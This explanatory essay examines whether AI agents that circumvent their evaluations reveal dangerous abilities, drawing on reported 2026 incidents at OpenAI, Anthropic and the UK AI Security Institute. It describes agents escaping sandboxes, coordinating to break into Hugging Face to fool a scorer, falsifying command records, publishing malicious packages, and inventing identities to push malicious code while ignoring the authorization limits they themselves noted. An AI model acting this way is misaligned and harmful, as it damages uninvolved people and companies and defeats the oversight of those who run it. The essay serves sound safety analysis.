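# Whether AI agents that circumvent their tests are showing a dangerous capability

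## What circumventing a test means, and what would make it a capability signal

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run commands, read the results and try again over many steps with little human help. Developers and government institutes give agents sets of tasks, called evaluations, to measure what they can do. Sometimes an agent circumvents the test by reaching a task's goal through a shortcut that the designers did not intend or had forbidden. Most such shortcuts are harmless, but in a few cases in 2026, agents used them to leave the isolated computers meant to contain them and enter another company's systems. People who test, build and defend against these models disagree about what such incidents prove.

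Even a harmless case shows the difficulty. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that asks agents to repair real bugs from the history of open-source software. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, gave agents internet access on this benchmark so that they could install the software they needed. When CAISI searched its old logs in 2025, it found that twice in 498 tasks, OpenAI's model o3 had gone online for a newer version of the code, where the bug was already fixed, and read the fix. The submitted repair passed. The logs show that o3 can guess that an answer exists, find it and use it, and that it sometimes will when it has internet access. They don't show whether o3 can repair the bug itself, which is what the task was meant to test.

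### What evaluators call cheating

The shortcut worked because the scorer, the program that decides whether an attempt succeeded, can check only a stand-in for the real goal. Evaluators rely on a scorer because they run too many attempts to grade by hand. When they want a working repair, for example, the scorer checks only that the code passes some tests. The same gap exists in capture-the-flag tasks, the usual format for cybersecurity evaluations. The agent must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a secret string, the flag, but it also gets full marks if it finds the flag in a past competitor's write-up. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, call that "solution contamination". They reserve "grader gaming" for solutions that satisfy the scorer without doing the task, as when a model switches off a failing check instead of repairing the fault behind it.

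An older name for this behavior is reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning, in which developers let a model attempt tasks and strengthen whatever earned a high score, including tricks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing program that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. The term fits evaluations loosely. As the independent evaluator METR points out in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a model receives no reward for its score on an evaluation, so a shortcut there is evidence of a habit it picked up in training.

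Three evaluators define cheating differently. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, defines it by the agent's action. In its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an agent cheats when it acts outside the task's scope, or against its explicit rules, to reach the goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit. The label does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive. METR defines cheating by its result. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR uses the word when a model "improves evaluation performance" by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. Hamin and Edelman define cheating by its effect on the measurement. In their definition, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how it was built, and solves the task in a way that makes the measurement invalid, even if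 it breaks no rule. CAISI's *Background* to the same work defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood it.

One incident at UK AISI shows how these definitions differ. The institute had misconfigured a cybersecurity task, which made it impossible to solve. The model under test kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert. It did no damage and leaked nothing, though the institute thinks it could have succeeded against less secure systems. UK AISI presents this as a particularly stark example of cheating. It is hardly cheating under a literal reading of the other two definitions, because the model solved nothing, its score did not improve, and an unsolvable task had no valid measurement to spoil.

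In practice, the other two evaluators apply their definitions more loosely than the wording suggests. CAISI keeps a separate list of unsuccessful cheating, such as guessing at flags. METR counted as reward hacking some runs in which an agent tried to read contest answers that did not exist, although it doubted that this was really cheating. Still, the wording differs because the evaluators have different purposes. They can ignore failed attempts if they only want accurate scores, but not if they want to know whether a model might break out of a laboratory.

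### Grading a circumvention by the barrier crossed

None of the definitions separates a trivial shortcut from an alarming one. For that it helps to ask what stood in the agent's way.

1. *A public answer looked up.* On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges from past competitions, CAISI found three cases of GPT-5 and one of o3 solving a challenge with a flag or walkthrough from the web. Nothing stood in the way.
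2. *A leaky scorer exploited.* GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to draw out information about a hidden set of tests, according to METR. The agent has to work out how the marking operates and find a flaw in it.
3. *A permission limit defeated.* UK AISI saw models try to raise their own privileges on machines that were not the target of the task, including the machine they were running on.
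4. *A network boundary crossed.* Evaluators usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that limits what the agent can reach. In July 2026 models under test at OpenAI got from such an environment to the open internet.
5. *An outside party's system entered.* The same models went on into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for the answers to their test.

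The order tracks how far the agent has gone beyond its authority and how much harm it could do there, but it tracks skill much less reliably. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes 18 tasks that all involve breaking out of a software container. Some rely on common configuration mistakes that a security professional would exploit in under half an hour, and large models did well on those. The models in the original study never succeeded at the two hardest difficulty levels. An outside system can also be easy to enter if its owner has left a password in public view, and OpenAI (2026) found that its models had used several such exposed credentials. An agent's crossing a boundary is therefore weak evidence of its ability unless we know how well the boundary was built.

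### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Suppose a tester leaves an agent in a room with a difficult form to fill in. A completed copy is in the next room, behind a door that somebody forgot to lock. The agent opens the door and copies the answers.

Suppose an agent working on a form opens an unlocked door without being asked. Capability is what the agent can do when it tries, under stated conditions, and here it has shown that it can turn a handle. Propensity is how often it does such a thing unasked, and one instance shows that the rate is above zero. Opportunity is a feature of the environment, in this case the unlocked door. If the door is locked, an agent that tries the handle and gives up has shown the propensity but no skill with locks, while an agent that picks the lock has shown both. An agent that keeps working on the form has revealed nothing about its skill with locks, since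 it may be able to pick them but choose not to.

Opportunity alone can greatly change the number of incidents. METR found that the same model, o3, reward hacked more than 43 times as often on one suite of research tasks as on another. METR's leading guess was that o3 could see the entire scoring function on the first suite, but those tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different.

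Official documents make similar distinctions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes abilities that could undermine human control from propensities, meaning how often and why systems use those abilities. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to consider propensities and "affordances" (roughly, opportunities) as well as capabilities.

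A circumvention is a capability signal, then, if a less able agent would have been less likely to produce it. Bayes' rule puts this exactly:

odds that the agent is able, after the observation = odds before × P(observation | able) ÷ P(observation | not able)

When the question is whether an agent can pick locks, seeing it walk through an unlocked door gives a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely changes the odds, while seeing it pick a lock gives a very large ratio. The absence of lock-picking is weak evidence of inability if the agent would rarely pick a lock even when able. For example, if an able agent would pick the lock in only one run out of a hundred, ten runs without incident multiply the odds that it is able by 0.99^10, or about 0.90, so the tester should be nearly as worried as before.

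### Escape, bypass and replication

The abilities at issue are sandbox escape, security bypass and autonomous replication, and they make different demands.

Sandbox escape means reaching systems or networks outside the sandbox without permission. The agent's operators have already given it a computer on which to run commands, so it needs only a weakness in the boundary and the skill to find and use it. Marchand and colleagues count an escape when the agent reads a file on the host machine, outside the container. They don't name the weakness, but they do tell the agent to escape, so the test doesn't measure its propensity to try unprompted. The test also doesn't measure stealth, which an agent in a monitored laboratory might need, because nobody watches for intruders.

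Security bypass means defeating an access control, such as a login or a permission limit. To do this, an agent needs either a credential it should not have or a flaw in the control. It can do this while staying inside its sandbox. If the sandbox is poorly sealed, the agent can also leave it without defeating any control.

Autonomous replication is the most demanding capability, because a model must copy itself to new computers and keep the copies running without human help. That takes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a machine powerful enough to run them, and the software that turns a model into an agent. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which agents broke into vulnerable computers and set up working copies there. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model whose weights anyone can download,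 succeeded in 6–19% of attempts, and a successful copy could repeat the process on a new target. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, but it was copying Qwen's weights. To copy itself, a model like Opus would first have to obtain its own weights, which its developer guards.

### Why a planned test gives only a lower bound

A planned test is an evaluation built to measure a named ability. An agent that passes without cheating has that ability under the conditions of the test. Cheating makes a pass unreliable evidence of the ability, which is why METR's standard method marks detected cheating as failure. An agent that fails may lack the ability, or it may have had too little time, poor tools or a trained reluctance to try. It may also have recognised the test and behaved differently. The Singapore AI Safety Institute therefore treats the worst behaviour found in an assessment as only a lower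 bound on the worst the model could do, and holds that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

The problem is clearest with computing budgets. Marchand and colleagues found that the rate of successful escapes rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. They stopped their first runs at 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, and ran later models to 100 million. A score taken at the smaller budget depends on where the evaluators chose to stop, and the model may be capable of much more.

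An unplanned demonstration, in which an ability appears in a setting nobody built to measure it, can raise that lower bound because the agent is no longer limited to the designers' tasks and success criterion. OpenAI's incident of July 2026 began inside a planned test, a very hard cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, which the company ran with reduced safeguards to estimate the most its models could do. OpenAI reports that before the incident there were 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. That unsolved set accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. The planned test had recorded only failure on those tasks, while agents stuck on them were breaking into a real company's servers, which did not raise their scores. OpenAI had already concluded in July that "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world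 settings".

Capability means ability under stated conditions, but the conditions of an unplanned demonstration are unknown until investigators reconstruct them, which weakens it as evidence. In July the agents pooled their work across runs that should have been separate, and the ones that drove the incident used enormous amounts of reasoning. They therefore showed the ability of a well-resourced group rather than that of one model in one run.

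There are three views of what such an incident proves. The first is that it demonstrates a dangerous ability, because an agent that has crossed a real barrier has shown that it can. OpenAI accordingly calls the July events a "warning shot". The second is that it shows what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Supporters of this view can cite UK AISI's finding that more capable models did not attempt to cheat more often. The third is that it mainly shows that the test was faulty. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* comes close to this view. In its account, the lasting lessons are old ones about isolating code and guarding credentials, and only the intruder's speed and autonomy are new.

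## The incidents of 2026 on which the dispute turns

Supporters of all three views argue from the same few events, most of which became public within three weeks in the summer of 2026. In the three best documented cases, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI were measuring how well models could attack computer systems. Each had switched off the filters that normally stop a model from carrying out an attack, because a model that refuses to attack reveals little about how well it can. Agents then acted against real people and companies that had no part in the tests.

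### OpenAI and Hugging Face

ExploitGym, the evaluation at the centre of the July incident, gives an agent a program with a specified weakness and asks it to capture a flag by exploiting that weakness. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the instructions ruled out every other method and warned that using one would count as failure. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. OpenAI had asked both organisations to examine how its agents behaved. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own account of the incident leaves out the exact prompt.

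OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks in early July, some with budgets large enough to keep them running for days. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model of similar size.

OpenAI ran the models without its production classifiers, which block high-risk cyber activity in its public products. It also left out the standing instructions and automatic reviews that apply to its customers' agents. It did not run its chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. OpenAI has since concluded that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

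The early signs came two months before the intrusion, during training. On May 8 an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, which it could not open because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. It tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied agents with software. Four days later another agent that lacked a file left a note on the same service to ask whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned.

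By May 26, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the service, partly by using information from the board. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed some forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the next alarm, in July, did not know the board existed. On May 26, other agents used exposed credentials of Hugging Face users to create a repository on that company's platform, though OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July attack.

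On June 26 agents working on ExploitGym used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights over the software service. A security tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the alert to the evaluation and the message board, and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Agents went on using the service so heavily that it crashed on July 4. OpenAI then found the agents' administrator account, took the service offline and rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the board. It restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

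A day later agents had internet access again and had set up a new board. On July 10 one of them found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them for the others. From July 11 agents combined credentials like these with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. In less than 13 hours they went from running commands on a single server to having administrator-level access in several parts of the company's infrastructure.

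According to OpenAI, agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and had complete control of at least one. The agents downloaded four private code repositories, took production credentials and read a limited amount of internal data, some of which they copied into public datasets. They also altered a private repository and proposed a change to its code, which nobody merged. An agent took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. OpenAI also identified four accounts on other services that agents had entered with exposed credentials during the incident.

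Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through monitoring that uses language models to sort through security signals. On July 13 it locked out the agents that were still active. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. By then the company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not yet know which model was behind it.

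On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI received an alert about a different attack, in which agents had gained administrator control of a computing cluster in OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). While investigating that alert on July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in its own clean-up. OpenAI went public on July 21, having learned of the break-in at Hugging Face about a week after it happened.

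The known harm is mainly exposed data and the work of cleaning up. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, and found no tampering with its public models, datasets or published software. When it disclosed the attack, it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's later technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. By July 25 it had stopped all use of the research model.

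### What METR and Redwood Research found

On August 26, OpenAI published its technical report and the outside investigators published theirs. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents that communicated on the board between July 8 and July 13. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board took part.

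The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In July OpenAI had said the models were after the test's solutions, but the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task within hours of setting up the board. They did not submit the flags because they had read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags at once and received full marks.

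The investigators had an AI model label the motives in the written reasoning of a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found interest in the scorer in 97 of them, and interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, and they often found the two motives hard to separate. In its August summary, OpenAI still names looking up solutions online as a primary driver, and also describes the agents' efforts to get past the scorer.

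The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits. One noted that "The user only authorizes target server" and not Hugging Face's infrastructure. A few agents declined to take part, and one dropped its plan to email the owner of a private dataset after another agent vetoed it. But such concerns rarely changed what an agent did. The investigators searched the transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

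About 7% of the transcripts also contained false entries, in which agents had made one command look like another. Wijk and colleagues saw only small and obvious tests of this method. The agents' stated purpose was to deceive the automated scorer. The investigators found little reasoning about deceiving people, though they could not rule out having missed some.

The investigators had limited access. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI set the period they could examine, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they mark it, and METR took no payment. They could not run the research model, and they had to request data from OpenAI's systems because they could not retrieve it directly. They believe the transcripts they received cover a bit over 90% of the agents'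 activity on the board in the main week.

There were about 1,300 of those transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which was far more than three people could read in the time they had. They therefore left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It made a number of errors that they were slow to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They also could not rule out that it had lied to them. Their remit did not cover the events of May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the extent of the security damage or the origin of the behaviour in training.

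### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. Across six of those runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. Irregular, a company that builds and helps run such tests for Anthropic, supplied the environment for all six.

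The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges set in fictional companies. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that its environment was simulated and that it had no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the internet connection was open, so Claude had no boundary to break through. It used basic methods to get into the organisations' systems and did not find or exploit any complex vulnerability. Anthropic had removed the classifiers and monitoring that accompany its released models, but the models being tested kept their safety training.

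The most harmful case involved Claude Opus 4.7. The model's fictional target had the same name as a real company's web address. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company and attacked it. It obtained credentials and entered a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Anthropic added in a later assessment that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

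In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the public registry from which most Python programmers install their tools. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address. After failing to find a free number, it tried several ways to get money to buy one, then found an email provider that required neither a phone number nor payment. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

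In the third case, an internal research model could not reach its intended target. It scanned roughly 9,000 other targets on the internet and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic initially explained these attacks by what the models believed about whether they were acting on real systems. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was a real company, but kept going. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 considered early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that it was not on the real internet, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. The research model treated its targets as simulated for most of the run, but stopped once it realised that the system it had entered was unrelated to the challenge.

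Anthropic later withdrew part of that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. In the meantime, it had re-run the models from points in the original records, sometimes after editing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model kept attacking in most of the re-runs, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when the edited record contained hints that nobody had authorised the attack. In July Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure, but it now says they showed biased reasoning and recklessness.

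Nobody noticed the three incidents when they happened. Anthropic began its review on July 23, halted its cybersecurity evaluations the same day and had identified the incidents by July 24. On July 27 it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected the intrusions.

In August, while collecting records for an independent review by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity. According to Axios, Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing before release.

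### The AI Security Institute's tests

UK AISI was running its own cybersecurity tests in the same month. It was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack, and had run seven models on them 122 times in all. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 occasions, in 10 of those runs, on which an agent took action on the live internet beyond the scope of the test. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind.

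The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. The developers had turned off their cyber classifiers at the institute's request. The instructions did not tell agents to stay off the live internet or to leave real people alone, because the institute had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. But in other runs, agents took unsanctioned action even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

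Most of the 19 actions belong to one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project. No one had instructed the agent to deceive anybody. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding assistants, to run its code.

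These actions began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Within about an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. The institute published its account on August 4.

The maintainer had refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of one of the agent's files had opened it only in a secure environment. UK AISI found some limited effects but no real-world harm. It warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant. The agents did not try to break out of the institute's sandbox or attack its systems. The institute has not determined when the agents understood they were dealing with real people, and describes the evidence so far as mixed.

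### The incidents side by side

The agents reached the internet in different ways. OpenAI's agents did so by defeating the isolation around them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts the company's own incidents, in which a misconfiguration left the connection open, with UK AISI's, in which the testers had provided access.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
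| Scale | About 700 agents in a joint attack | Seven runs in four incidents | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| Models | Internal research model (about 95% of agents), GPT-5.6 Sol | Early Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, internal research model | Mythos 5 (17 actions), GPT-5.6 Sol (2) |
| Instructions | Use only the specified weakness | This is a simulation without internet access | No ban on acting online or approaching people |
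| Way onto the internet | Through previously unknown flaws | Connection open by mistake | Connection open on purpose |
| First to notice | Hugging Face, during the attack | Anthropic, in a later search of its records | UK AISI, three days after the first action |
| Known harm | Loss of credentials, private code and some internal data | Loss of credentials and data, deleted records, malicious code on 15 systems | Limited effects, no real-world harm found |

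## The view that a circumvention demonstrates a dangerous ability

OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot", meaning evidence that highly capable agents without proper safeguards can now get past technical barriers, coordinate without permission and do dangerous things without being told to. In its technical report, OpenAI makes the stronger claim that the incident demonstrated that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", that is, working systems strengthened against intruders. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called the attack a turning point because it was the first that AI had "conceived, designed, and executed". After the outside investigators published their findings, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

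Ajeya Cotra, one of those investigators, sees the incident as a step towards loss of control. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that, compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra's scenario begins with a rogue deployment, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Such agents could bring newer, more capable models into their group and compromise the company's monitoring. Meanwhile, the company would give them more and more of its work, and governments and armed forces might come to depend on the same systems.

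The incident is the basis for only part of that forecast. Cotra measures the jump along what the essay calls "propensity dimensions", such as how widely the agents cooperated and how ambitious and deceptive they were. Cotra expects that within six months frontier agents will be able to keep a rogue deployment going, because capabilities are advancing so fast, but the agents did not show this ability in July. OpenAI's claim is more directly about ability, so it is the better one to test.

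### The argument in steps

Set out formally, the reasoning is short:

1. Agents left their sandbox and broke into another company's production systems, and no human helped them.
2. What an agent has done, it can do.
3. Doing this is a dangerous ability by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks, or is part of one.
4. So anyone who had rated the model's ability lower must raise the estimate, whatever planned tests had shown.

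The argument does not depend on motive, which is much of its appeal. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers whether they were looking for the answers or trying to learn how the scorer worked.

The argument is strongest for OpenAI's incident. In Anthropic's tests, the internet connection was already open and Claude used basic methods, so its behavior demonstrated less ability. In the longest effort in UK AISI's tests, the agent showed some skill at inventing identities, but the maintainer refused the code, so the test did not show that the agent could get malicious code accepted.

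### Who helped the agents

An unprompted success can reveal more about a model's abilities than a coached one, because a coached success doesn't show whether the model could have managed the parts that the coach supplied. Marchand and colleagues told their agents to escape, and ExploitGym names the weakness that an agent should use. No human told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face in July, and their instructions ruled it out. The agents had to think of the plan, choose a target and find flaws that the owners did not know about, with no assurance that a way in existed. If a model does this against instructions, someone who asked for it and provided good tools could presumably get at least as much.

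However, most of the agents had help from one another. Wijk and colleagues note that agents on the message board received requests and assignments that they may have taken for instructions. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because its task did not cover Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued as if somebody had authorised it.

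The few agents that opened the attack therefore succeeded unprompted, while the success of the hundreds that joined later was closer to a coached one. The help also carried over to a different internal model. According to OpenAI, agents running on that model regained administrator access on July 19 by using material that earlier agents had left behind.

### Why one success outweighs many quiet runs

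A break-in during a test is strong evidence that the agent has the ability to break in, since it has done so. A run without a break-in is much harder to interpret, because the agent may not have tried.

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of a public product, although these do not remove the model's ability to break in.

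Suppose a model that can break in does so once in 10 runs under the research setup and once in 1,000 under the product setup. A tester who watches 100 runs of the product will see no break-in about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905), so a clean record there is very weak evidence that the model can't break in. Under the research setup, the probability of seeing no break-ins in 100 runs would be about 0.00003 (0.9^100), so a clean record would be good evidence that the model can't do it.

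A lack of success therefore counts as evidence against an ability when there is reason to expect that agents tried. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists "noteworthy absences of evidence" among the things that informed its findings. The July records include such a case. Wijk and colleagues saw no general method of fooling the scorer succeed by July 13, and a lack of trying can't explain this because agents had worked on such methods for days.

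Even so, the limit held only briefly for one of the projects. Some agents had been trying to swap the programs they had to attack for easier versions, but the investigators never saw the swap work. In *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Cotra said that OpenAI's report appears to show agents on a different model finding the earlier messages and completing the swap on July 19. The earlier failure was evidence only about what one model could do with one week's work.

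Failures on ExploitGym itself are even weaker evidence that an agent lacks the ability. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit through the specified weakness. Able and unable agents both score zero on an impossible task, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. People who hold the demonstration view are right to give such zeros no weight against a real intrusion. But an evaluator who counts every success and explains away every failure can only revise estimates of ability upwards. To avoid that, the evaluator has to check that the success was not a fluke.

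### Skill or the number of attempts

Somebody who hits the bullseye once in ten thousand throws is not good at darts. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and most of them never found the message board. If each of n independent runs has a probability p of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 10,000 runs and p = 1/10,000, the chance of at least one escape is about 63%. A single escape in a batch of that size could therefore happen even if each agent had very little ability to escape. Step 2 of the argument would still be true, but we could infer almost nothing from it about what the next agent will do.

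Pure luck is unlikely to explain the circumventions, because agents succeeded repeatedly, including after a repair. According to OpenAI, on July 9 two agents independently gained full control of the machine that hosted their sandboxes. Agents had also regained internet access within about a day of OpenAI's restarting its evaluations on the rebuilt software service, using a different flaw from the one OpenAI had just dealt with. However, several of the routes to the internet ran through that same service, so the repeated escapes are evidence of its weakness as well as of the agents' skill.

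Defenders of this view can also accept the low rate and argue that the risk depends on the chance that at least one agent succeeds. Developers now run agents by the tens of thousands, and one success is enough to do harm. This is correct as a claim about risk, but the estimate then applies to a whole batch of agents, and the runs in the July batch were not independent.

### One agent or seven hundred

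Agents that share their discoveries are much more likely to break in than agents working separately. Suppose that a break-in takes three separate discoveries and that each agent, running the same model, has a 1% chance of making each one. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three. Among 1,000 agents working separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.1%. If the 1,000 agents share what they find, any of them can supply each discovery, and the chance rises above 99.9%.

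OpenAI believes something like this happened, and writes that pooling amplified the agents' capabilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". Wijk and colleagues also judge that the group reached several milestones that even very long-running single agents of similar capability probably could not have.

A lone agent could not have learned anything from some of these experiments, because an agent's run ends when it submits its answer and it never sees what the scorer does next. Agents on the board arranged for their submissions to send information about the scorer back to the others. Some looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to risk their own tasks for such experiments.

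The investigators qualify this judgement, though, saying that without more experiments it is hard to know how difficult the milestones were, or how much of the coordination helped the agents rather than distracting them. OpenAI quotes one agent complaining that others had ignored its requests to pause and were blocking its work.

The list of milestones mostly covers cheating the scorer and does not include the break-in at Hugging Face. Single agents did much of the work of the break-in. One agent found the working credentials on July 10 and the first way to extract data from the company's servers the next morning. That afternoon, another agent was the first to run its own commands there. OpenAI attributes the main chain of compromise to an instance of its research model.

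One GPT-5.6 Sol agent repeated a technique that another agent had already discovered and ran code on a Hugging Face server, but the system blocked its attempts to get wider access. This shows that Sol can use a known technique to get into a defended system, but it is weak evidence that Sol could have discovered the technique.

Most likely, individual agents running on the research model could find serious flaws, and working as a group made the attack broad and fast. Running that model alone, with the same budget and no message board, would test this. But OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that even its own researchers could not access it.

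A defender of the argument can answer that capability always depends on conditions, and that having a thousand copies with a shared message board is a condition like any other. Companies also create such conditions on purpose, and OpenAI had trained this model to collaborate. OpenAI now advises other organisations to prepare for attackers who deliberately use groups of agents. The answer is sound as long as the claim states the condition, because the ability of a thousand copies working together to break into a company does not mean that one copy can.

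### Whether safety frameworks call the ability dangerous

Step 3 depends on what the frameworks say, and people have argued mainly about OpenAI's. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach Critical, the framework's highest level of danger, in two ways in cybersecurity. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. Or it can devise and carry out a novel attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

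Several policy advocates thought that the July attack met this standard. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Nolan (2026) that "it looks awfully like" the internal model had met it. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed, based on a plain reading of the standard. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack did not meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about it.

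Johnson also saw the main difficulty, which is that the agents may not meet the first definition. It requires flaws of all severity levels, and it's unclear whether those the agents used would qualify. It also requires many critical systems, and the agents got into only a few organisations' systems. The second definition suits the argument better because it has neither requirement and because OpenAI later described the environments the agents attacked as hardened.

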